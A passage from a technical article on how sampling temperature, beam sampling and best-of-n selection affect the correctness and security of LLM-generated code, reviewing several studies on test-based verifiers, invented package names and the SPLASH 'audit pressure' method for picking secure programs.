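Their score also doesn't require a program to work. They reviewed by hand 200 programs generated at a temperature of 1 and judged that 94.5% did what the prompt asked. That is surprisingly high for models that solved between 10% and 35% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt at a temperature of 0.2, although the tasks differ. The study is therefore good evidence against using greedy decoding with these models, but weak evidence that a high temperature gives users more programs that are both secure and correct.

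#### The loss on a model trained for security

Huang and colleagues required both properties:

| Temperature | pass@1 | Secure share of working programs | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.7% | 88.8% | 68.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised secure-pass@1 mostly by improving correctness. If pass@1 had improved but the secure share had stayed at 88.8%, secure-pass@1 would have risen by 7.9 points. The increase in the secure share added the remaining 3.8 points.

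Both parts fit the opening example with the probabilities reversed. This model already wrote secure code most of the time, so lowering the temperature made secure code even more likely. Huang and colleagues describe low-temperature decoding as a way to avoid unlikely continuations, which are often vulnerable. That holds for a model whose likely continuations are secure. They did not vary the temperature of the original Seed-Coder-8B, 27% of whose working programs were vulnerable at their standard setting of 0.1.

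Lowering the temperature in the experiment may also have made the steering much stronger, in addition to reducing randomness. The method adds a small bonus or penalty to each token's logit during generation, and software usually applies temperature after such adjustments. If that was the order here, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies a token's odds against an unadjusted one by about 1.9 at a temperature of 0.8 and by 148 at 0.1. The result may therefore not carry over to a model that has only had secure training.

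#### The small differences across 20 models

Flood tested temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures ranged from 0.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.1 for Qwen 3 Coder, and averaged 1.6. He concludes that temperature is "a significant security parameter" and that 70% of models improve at higher settings.

His repeated runs make most of these differences hard to interpret. When he ran each model five times at a temperature of 1.0, the gap between its best and worst runs ranged from 3 to 13 points and averaged 6.65. Five runs at one temperature therefore varied about four times as much as single runs at five temperatures.

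The comparison is only approximate. Scores in the repeated runs averaged about 11 points higher than those at the same temperature in the main comparison, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. But even if the noise in the main comparison were only a third as large, it would produce an average gap of 2.2 points, more than the 1.6 he observed. Which temperature scores best for an individual model in these figures is therefore mostly due to chance.

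Still, 17 of the 20 models scored higher at temperature 1.0 than at 0, which would be unlikely if temperature had no effect and the models' errors were independent. The average rise was 0.6 points, in the same direction as Lee and colleagues' result but less than one-fiftieth the size. Flood's detectors examine the code without running it, so the rise may not mean that more programs were both working and secure.

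Other inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The average security score in the main test appears as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. GPT-5.2's best score is 65.5% at temperature 0 in one table, but 61.1% at temperature 0.5 in another, which lists 59.3% at temperature 0.

The repeated runs are more useful for showing how individual tasks behave. About a third of the tests varied substantially from run to run, and 13.8% swung between a perfect score and zero. One model sometimes told an XML parser not to load external files and sometimes left that protection out. The average can stay stable despite such swings because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. For a developer who needs one particular function, whether that function is in the unstable third matters much more than a change of less than a point in the average.

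None of the three studies tested a recent, untuned model at several temperatures for both correctness and security, which is the combination most users would want to know about. They also provide little evidence about reasoning models. Flood left o1, o3 and o3-mini out of his temperature test, and his GPT-5 models probably ran without reasoning, because OpenAI generally accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off.

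Changes to the prompt can have much larger effects than any in Flood's temperature test. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote the same tasks at four levels of clarity without mentioning security. Among working programs, the share with access-control flaws rose from 14% with the clearest prompts to 50% with the vaguest. The share with injection-type flaws stayed at about 31%, so clearer prompts don't reduce every type of flaw.

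### Beam sampling against nucleus sampling

Temperature is only one way to favour likely programs. Fu and colleagues also compared nucleus sampling (temperature 0.4, top-p 0.95) with beam sampling, a random variant of beam search that keeps 25 partial programs and samples their extensions.

| Model | pass@1, nucleus → beam | secure-pass@1, nucleus → beam | Secure share of all working programs, nucleus → beam |
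|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9% → 61.4% | 26.1% → 33.8% | 52% → 55% |
| SVEN | 43.0% → 55.2% | 29.1% → 36.3% | 68% → 66% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 70.8% → 77.6% | 38.9% → 46.1% | 55% → 59% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 73.9% → 78.4% | 43.6% → 50.5% | 59% → 64% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.4% → 82.2% | 46.5% → 49.9% | 63% → 61% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 78.8% → 80.7% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 59% → 58% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 75.5% → 81.7% | 44.5% → 49.0% | 59% → 60% |

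Beam sampling produced more working programs with all seven models and more programs that were both secure and correct with six of them. The ratio of secure-pass@1 to pass@1 (last column) did not change consistently, so the gain came mainly from correctness, as it did when Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature.

Fu and colleagues' own measure of security among working programs, secure@1_pass, however, fell under beam sampling with all seven models, by between 2 and 11 points. But the measure is an average over prompts, and a prompt with no working program counts as zero. If nucleus sampling produces ten programs for a prompt and the only one that works is secure, the prompt scores 100%. If beam sampling produces ten near-identical programs for the same prompt and all of them fail, the prompt scores 0%. The fall therefore largely reflects less varied output, and it doesn't show that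 a working program from beam sampling is more likely to be vulnerable.

The same lack of variety makes beam sampling a poor way to generate many different programs to choose from. Beam sampling also takes much more computation than sampling a single program, and few APIs offer it.

### Invented package names

A high temperature poses a clearer security risk when a program depends on outside packages. Models sometimes import or recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the name can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to install it.

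Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The rate rose with temperature. This fits how temperature works, since raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. A package name often consists of several tokens, and one unlikely token is enough to turn a real name into an invented one.

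Lowering the temperature reduces the number of invented package names but doesn't eliminate them. In one study that repeated prompts that had led to invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions. The model assigns these names a high probability, so it would tend to repeat them at a low temperature, and names that recur reliably are also the most useful to an attacker. Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have registered it, but checking it against a list of approved packages works at any temperature.

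### What to set

Users who want a single program first need to know what kind of code the model is most likely to generate. They can test this by generating 10 to 20 programs for each of a few typical tasks at a temperature of 1 and counting how many are both correct and secure. If most are, lowering the temperature should help. If most work but are insecure, a lower temperature will make the code more consistently insecure, and a higher one is unlikely to solve the problem. In that case, effort is better spent on improving the prompt, switching models or adding a control aimed at the specific weakness.

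When a model generates many programs, variety is useful only if something checks the results. In the opening example, at a temperature of 1, a user who picks one of ten programs at random still gets a safe one only 30% of the time.

| Situation | Starting point |
|---|---|
| One program, model without reasoning that usually writes secure code | temperature 0.1 to 0.2 |
| One program, older completion model | 0.2, checking for repetition and code that does not compile |
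| Many programs with a reliable check, model without reasoning | 0.6 to 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 or above |
| Open-weight reasoning model, one program or many | the developer's recommended setting, often about 0.6 |
| Closed model with fixed sampling | default setting; repeat the request to get several programs |

These values are starting points to test on the user's own tasks. If programs generated at 0.6 are nearly identical, a higher temperature may add useful variety. If most programs no longer compile at 1.0, the failures outweigh the benefit of extra variety, and the temperature should be lower.

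## Generating several programs and selecting one with tests

A user who samples several programs needs a way to choose one of them. The usual method is best-of-n. With tests as the verifier, it has four steps:

1. Sample *n* programs for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run every program on the tests, in an isolated environment with a time limit.
3. Discard each program that fails a test.
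4. If several programs remain, break the tie by picking one at random, taking the one whose outputs agree with most of the others, or having a second model score them. If none remains, return nothing and pass the task to a person or a stronger model.

The method improves security only if the tests include attacks, since both versions of `find_user` pass the two ordinary tests.

### Coverage and selection

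Best-of-n succeeds when at least one of the *n* programs is correct and the verifier selects a correct one. Coverage, the share of tasks that meet the first condition, equals pass@k with *k* = *n* and cannot fall as *n* grows. Selection depends on the verifier and may not improve with more samples.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues in which the model must edit a code repository so that the benchmark's tests pass. Coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

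These are coverage figures, and a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's tests to identify the successful attempts. Brown and colleagues also studied selection without tests, using mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) selected a correct answer for at most about 41% of problems. For more than half the problems, a correct answer was among the samples but the selection method did not select it.

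Software tests can also be unreliable verifiers, as Brown and colleagues found in their own experiments. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky test suites, which gave different results when run again on the same code. Some patches, for example, left the items of a Python set in arbitrary order and passed only when that order happened to be right. In CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement rules out.

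### The limit set by imperfect tests

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task with probability *p*. The tests accept every correct program, but they also accept a wrong one with probability *f*. A sampled program is then both correct and accepted with probability *p*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that an accepted program is correct is therefore

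$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of samples. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, a hundred samples contain on average 30 correct programs and 7 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted program is correct 81% of the time. With *p* = 0.05 and the same tests, they contain on average 5 correct programs and 9.5 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted program is correct 34% of the time.

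More samples only make it more likely that the tests accept something. For the harder task, with a random choice among accepted programs, the results are:

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| 30 | 79% | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 66% | 0% |

At 100 samples, a correct program is almost certainly in the pile, but the user gets a wrong one two times out of three.

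The derivation rests on two assumptions. One is that the tests never reject a correct program. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a version without it. If the tests accept a correct program with probability *t*, then *tp* replaces *p* in both places where *p* stands alone:

$$\frac{tp}{tp+(1-p)f}$$

If the tests reject half of all correct programs, the 81% in the first example becomes 68%.

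The other assumption is that the samples are independent draws for one task, which isn't true of an agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again. The formula also fails if *p* is an average over many tasks that differ in difficulty. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

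### When further attempts do harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often accepted programs are wrong. The study used the original tests for HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, as the verifier. It then checked the accepted programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote code that also converted each number to an integer. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers, but it failed the extended tests, which included fractions.

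Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For some weak models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, and no number of attempts could change this with those tests. This is compatible with the cheap model's success on SWE-bench Lite, where selection and final grading used the same tests, so grading could not detect false acceptances.

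Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests, and 0 to each task where no program passed. Even though they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

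It may seem odd that later attempts are worse, since each sample is drawn in the same way as the first. The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, and every rejection is evidence that the current task is a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%, and the tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. Those figures give:

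| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

If an error does *c* times as much harm as a correct program does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the last column is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1, 80% when *c* is 4 and 91% when *c* is 10. In this example, the user should make at most two attempts when *c* is 1, one when it is 4 and none when it is 10. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that when *c* was 10, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where people who rechecked accepted answers found more errors among those that had taken many attempts.

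The small optimal numbers of attempts may not apply in other settings. HumanEval's original tests cover few cases, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. For the Code Llama and Command families, errors rose much more slowly with extra attempts, so the optimal number of attempts was far higher when errors carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also studied only human-written tests and removed tasks on which the original tests rejected programs that the extended tests accepted.

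### What later measurements add

Tests can miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. These percentages are *f*, the chance that a wrong program passes. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which can be lower for a strong model even when *f* is higher, because the model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. A team that switches to a better model can't assume that its tests will still catch the same share of wrong programs.

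False rejections matter more than the early work suggested. In one of Iyengar's experiments, a language model judged patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had checked for quality. With only one patch per issue, discarding those that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no others to replace them. A strict threshold started to help once there were several patches per issue. Developers can also mistake faulty tests for faulty code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that its benchmark's developers found 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work, and that they had first blamed the model in all but one case.

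### Building a better verifier

Running more tests lowers the false-positive rate, but the rate can remain high. For two small Qwen models on CodeContests, *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 80% to 86% with one test and 51% to 60% with ten.

Someone also has to write the tests, and for a new task the model often does. A test needs an input and the expected output, and working out that output can be as hard as solving the problem. A model that has misread the task may also write tests based on the same misreading. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 repository tasks. Of the patches that passed generated tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed a withheld evaluation.

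Execution voting selects a program without expected outputs. The user generates test inputs, runs every candidate program on each one, and groups the programs by what they return. For each input, every program in the largest group gets a vote, and the user selects the program with the most votes across all inputs. Suppose five programs are meant to compute a median. On the list 1, 2, 3, they all return 2, so this input doesn't help the user choose between them. On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, three programs return 2.5 and two return 2, so only the first three get a vote. The method fails when most candidates share an error, and it needs inputs on which the candidates return different results.

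Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs produce different outputs. The model receives a problem and the two programs, runs them on trial inputs over several turns, and uses the results to write a small program that generates a test input. The researchers first trained it on about 60,000 successful examples from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid input on which the programs differ, 0 for a valid input on which they agree, and −1 for an invalid input.

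The table gives the success rates when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote 64 candidates per problem and each execution-based method could use 512 inputs or tests:

| How the program was chosen | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| General reward model | 61.9% | 68.0% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| Generated tests with outputs (CodeT) | 69.8% | 70.5% | 32.1% | 21.3% | 40.1% |
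| Voting on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Voting on the trained agent's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

The general reward model, which scores code without running it, was hardly better than chance and sometimes worse. Training a verifier specifically for this task made a large difference. When selecting among programs generated by a 235-billion-parameter model, the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 47.3% on OJBench, compared with 43.2% for the 235-billion-parameter model without that training.

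The agent also found a wrong program that a benchmark had accepted. Two programs had passed the official tests for a problem about removing adjacent pairs of numbers, but on an input the agent found, one returned 159 and the other 167. The second had ignored the rule that the numbers must be adjacent. Such an input shows that the programs differ but not which one is right. In the table, the vote decides which program to select. Competitive programming suits this approach because each problem defines its valid inputs and usually has one right output, which is rarely true of a change to a large application.

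### Whole repositories

Tests that agents write for real repositories often accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, excluding those for which a basic test was easy to write. They ran the tests on 82,579 patches whose correctness was already known from the official tests.

| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
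|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

Even the best agent produced tests that reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9.2% of the issues. Some disagreements between the generated and official tests are matters of interpretation. One generated test rejected a correct patch because it gave no error message when a setting was empty, though neither the issue nor the official tests required one.

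The better test suite for selection depends on the number of attempts. As a rough illustration, suppose the rates above applied to a single task with *p* = 0.3. With one attempt, selecting with GPT-5.6-sol's strict tests would return a correct patch 15% of the time, compared with 23% for Claude Opus 4.8's more lenient tests. With ten attempts, the strict tests would do better, at 61% compared with 56%. Strict tests reject many correct patches, but this matters less when there are more to choose from.

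Selection can still give useful gains on such tasks. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined patches from four agents that used the model MiniMax-M2.7. The system runs the repository's tests on all the patches and looks for a test that some pass and others fail. If there is none, a language model adds, updates or deletes tests and tries again, using a record of the changes that didn't help. Once a test separates the patches, another agent examines the difference and picks a patch. The system solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.2% for a single agent and 80.6% for the best competing selection method. Without the repeated revision of the tests, the score fell by 9.2%, to below that of the single agent, which shows that a poor selector can do worse than a single attempt.

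Verifiers that read a patch without running it have also improved. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the report that a test run would produce. Using this model to choose among eight patches raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier trained verifiers reached about 59.5%. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent writes a list of criteria for each issue, and a model scores the patches against it. With 16 patches per issue from Qwen3-32B, selecting by these scores solved 40.6% of issues, compared with 33.6% when selecting with agent-written tests. These results come from fairly small open-weight models, where selection has more room to help.

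Verifying programs can take more tokens than generating them. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured a common workflow in which a model scores 16 attempts, tests filter the better-scoring half, and the scores determine which of the remaining attempts is selected. Generating the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue and verifying them about 1,050,000. They replaced the first round of scoring with a small classifier that reads the internal states the model computed while generating the attempts. This cut verification tokens by 62% and left the success rate at about 60%, but it requires open weights.

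### Choosing *n* and deciding when to stop

The most reliable way to choose *n* is to run a trial on past tasks where someone can check whether a program is really correct. Iyengar used 8 to 64 samples per task in most such trials and recorded which programs were correct and which the verifier accepted. Settings chosen from these data came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice on new tasks. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

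The user can also use these records to decide when to give up on a task. They can group the accepted programs by the attempt that produced them and find where the share of correct ones drops below *c*/(1 + *c*). Beyond that point, returning nothing is better, and the task may be too hard or the tests may be faulty. Switching to a second model may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar notes that 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified had not been solved by any of 175 submitted systems.

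If the tie-break is random, the user can sample one program at a time and stop at the first that passes, since further samples would not make the chosen program more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, stopping early gave about the same success rate as always using the full number of samples and cost 5% to 25% less. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability that a sample passes. This is 2.7 attempts in the example with *p* = 0.3 and 6.9 in the one with *p* = 0.05. Lenient tests also reduce the number of attempts, so a low number is not in itself a good sign.

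Execution voting cannot start until every candidate program has been generated, but the batch can be small. With eight candidates instead of 64, the agent trained by Ma and colleagues scored 73.1% on USACO and 73.6% on LiveCodeBench, within 1.4 points of its scores with 64. On the harder CodeForces problems, its score fell by 3.4 points.

A user can also use the budget to have the model revise a failed program instead of generating a new one. In *RepoZero* (2026), two agents running DeepSeek V3.1 wrote tests for their own repositories and had up to two rounds to fix what failed. Success rates rose from 43.8% to 52.1% for one agent and from 26.1% to 42.9% for the other. But once a model has revised its code to satisfy a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the code is correct, so some tests should stay hidden from the model until the final choice.

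## Selecting the most secure of several working programs

When several programs pass the functional tests, as both versions of `find_user` do, best-of-n selection based on those tests can only pick among them at random. Selecting with functional tests improves security only when insecure programs fail them more often than secure ones do.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested four open-weight models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five languages, each with functional and security tests. Of the working programs that the models wrote from a plain prompt, 29.2% failed the security tests. One task is to write a JavaScript function that stores a user's text in an HTTP response header. Qwen3-Coder-30B stored the text without checking for line breaks, which lets an attacker add headers. It made this mistake in all five samples,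 so no selection method could have found a secure one.

### How many samples it takes

Let *q* be the chance that a working sample for a given task is secure. If the samples are independent, *n* of them are all insecure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of seeing no secure program that a user is willing to accept, gives

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a risk of 5%, rounding up, the formula gives:

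| Chance that one sample is secure | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

Users rarely know *q*, and a few insecure samples are not enough to estimate it well. If *q* were 26%, a set of ten samples would still be entirely insecure about 5% of the time.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with an average rate across tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose that, across 100 tasks, a model always writes a secure program for 60, never does for 30, and does half the time for the other 10. One sample per task yields 65 secure programs on average. Ten samples per task, with a selector that always picks a secure program when there is one, yield an average of 60 + 10 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 70. Putting the average rate of 65% into the formula would suggest that three samples are enough for 95% of the tasks, but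 no number of samples can produce secure programs for more than 70 tasks.

### Most tasks come out the same way each time

Real models show a similar pattern. *SPLASH*, a study by researchers at Purdue University, the University of Texas at Dallas and Cisco, tested 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Most of the tasks (819) are Python problems from one benchmark, SecCodePLT, and the prompts never mention a security requirement. Each model wrote six programs per task, three at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.8. The researchers also tested two frontier models and two small agents on 80 of the tasks.

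| Model | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models (1.5 to 33 billion parameters) | 24% to 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21% |
| Two agents built on Qwen models (80 tasks) | 31% and 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (80 tasks) | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (80 tasks) | 6% |

For 86% of the 14,495 insecure working programs, all the other samples from the same model for the same task at the same temperature were also insecure. There were at most two other samples per program, so this doesn't prove that the models never write a secure version. If each sample had a 10% chance of being secure, two would both be insecure 81% of the time.

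But chance alone can't explain the 86%. Overall, 37% of the working programs were insecure, so if every task carried that risk, two siblings would both be insecure only 14% of the time. The 100 invented tasks, sampled three times each, would give 89%.

The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained only 6%. Some of the task's effect comes from the tests. Among the tasks on CWE-770, which concerns missing limits on resource use, 98% test a limit that isn't in the prompt. A model can pass such a test only by guessing, and more samples are unlikely to help.

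In Flood's repeated runs for IOActive, some tests swung between a perfect score and zero. This is compatible with the 86% if most prompts give a stable outcome and a minority change from run to run, in which case selection can help only with that minority.

### What a perfect picker could gain

Al Mamun and Uddin's results show the most that selection could achieve with newer models. They drew five samples per task, so their secure-pass@5 is the score that a perfect selector would reach. The last column is for their own method, SecGent, which finds the five CWE entries that best fit the task, adds them to the prompt, and allows up to two repairs guided by tests that the model wrote beforehand.

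| Model | One plain sample | Perfect pick from five plain samples | One SecGent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.9% | 63.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6% | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 92.1% |

A perfect picker would add between 6 and 22 points, and some of that gain would come from finding a program that works at all. For four of the five models, a single SecGent program did better than a perfect pick from five plain ones. The repairs explain only part of this advantage. Without them, SecGent still beat the perfect pick with Gemma (72.3%), Qwen3-Coder (65.0%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (89.4%).

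Even a perfect choice among several programs can score only slightly higher than a single attempt. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the coding agent Claude Code on 48 of the tasks and asked it to check that its code worked. A single session produced a correct and secure program 86.7% of the time, and a perfect pick from five sessions would have reached 87.5%. All five sessions produced insecure programs for the other six tasks. When the agent was also asked for secure code, the perfect-pick score rose to 91.7%.

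If every sample has the same flaw, a better prompt is likely to help more than further sampling. A model can often predict the relevant weakness from the task alone. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* gives a separate model only the coding task, has it list the likely weaknesses, and adds that list to the prompt as guidance.

### Audit pressure

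Even when the samples do differ, the signals that are easiest to compute are weak guides for choosing among them. In *SPLASH*, static analysers reported a flaw of the relevant type in 15% of insecure programs but also in 12% of secure ones, so an alert is little evidence that a program is insecure. The generating model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens, was not much better. When one insecure program was compared with one secure program, confidence was lower for the insecure one 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the CWEval tasks this fell to 47%.

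The SPLASH researchers instead have a second model, the auditor, read each finished program. The method has five steps:

1. Blank out the comments, so that a remark such as "prevent path traversal" can't persuade the auditor that the code does so.
2. Show the auditor the task and the program, and ask it to review the code for vulnerabilities as an attacker would, and to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
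3. Generate nothing. Feed the program's own tokens through the auditor as if they were its answer, and record the probability it gives to each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a prompt that asks for a review of readability and style.
5. Compare the two probabilities for each token.

The audit pressure of token *t* is

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(t)$$

A positive value means the auditor is less likely to copy the token in a security review than in a style review. The subtraction cancels most of the effect of anything that makes a token hard to copy in any review, such as an odd variable name.

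In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a program that evaluates a user's arithmetic expression with Python's `eval`, which runs whatever code the user enters. After the word `eval`, the auditor's security review assigned a 74% probability to `(ast`, the start of a safer version that parses the input first, and under 1% to the token the program actually used. The style review assigned that token 51%. The audit pressure is therefore at least ln(0.51/0.01), or 3.9.

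A missing check also lowers the probability that the security review assigns to the next line of code. If a program opens a file without validating its path, the review assigns a high probability to a check at that point and a low one to the code that opens the file.

To score a program, the method sets negative pressure values to zero, adds up the values within each statement and uses the highest total as the score. It selects the candidate with the lowest score. Adding up the values across the whole program would penalise long programs, because small random differences accumulate, and secure programs are often longer because they contain more checks.

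If security edits and style edits arise independently, the scores can also be converted to probabilities. For a statement with a total score of 3.9, an auditor that has copied everything before it has a 98% chance (1 − e⁻³·⁹) of beginning a security fix there. This is not the probability that the code is vulnerable.

### What the 74% means

The researchers tested selection on 1,305 pools, each made up of the working programs that one model wrote for one task. They kept only pools with at least one secure and one insecure program. The fixed auditor was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

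| Selection method | Secure picks |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% |
| Fewest relevant analyser findings | 55.7% |
| Highest confidence of the generating model | 64.7% |
| Audit pressure, each model auditing its own code | 67.5% |
| Asking the fixed auditor a yes/no question | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure from the fixed auditor | 74.3% |

The gain over random selection was about the same at both temperatures and also appeared on tasks not used to design the method. In pools of two candidates, audit pressure picked the secure program 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Small models were poor at auditing their own code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, audit pressure selected a secure program in 50% of pools, while plain confidence did so in 66%.

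The 74% applies only to pools that contain both secure and insecure working programs, so it is not the share of all generated programs that are secure. Only 13% of the 9,889 combinations of model and task (11 models and 899 tasks) produced such a mixed pool, so a gain of 20 points on those pools comes to less than three points overall. In the example with 100 tasks, a picker that was right 74% of the time on the ten mixed tasks would yield about 67 secure programs, compared with 65 from single samples.

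The yes/no question scores a program by the probability that the auditor answers "Yes" when asked whether the code contains a vulnerability. This matched audit pressure with one pass through the auditor instead of two. Most of the gain in selection therefore seems to come from having a capable second model review the code, and the contrast with a style review adds little.

Audit pressure does help locate flaws within a program. In 4,091 insecure programs, it ranked the vulnerable statement in the top three 85% of the time and first 58% of the time, compared with 9% first for a random order. The researchers used static analysers to help label those statements, which favours flaws that analysers can detect. They also tested the method on 808 pairs of insecure and corrected reference programs, where the correction marks the flaw. It ranked a changed line first 77% of the time, compared with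 27% for a random order.

### LLM judges as selectors

An LLM judge is easier to set up than audit pressure, which in practice requires an open-weight auditor because it needs token probabilities for a given text. *SPLASH* compares the two methods on a sample of 148 tasks and six models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. In the 120 pools that contained both secure and insecure programs, audit pressure chose a secure one 76.7% of the time (95% interval 69.2 to 83.3) and the judge 68.0% (62.7 to 73.6). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The judge was better at finding the flaw, with the vulnerable statement as its first choice in 70% of insecure programs, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

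It would be surprising if a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 were really better at judging security than GPT-5.6 Sol. The format may have limited GPT-5.6 Sol, which was asked to name vulnerable lines rather than score or compare the candidates. If it named no lines in several candidates, its output gave no basis for choosing among them.

Neither method works well as a pass-or-fail check. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, the judge flagged 21% of the insecure programs and audit pressure flagged 32%. Adding static analysers to audit pressure raised the latter figure to 37%.

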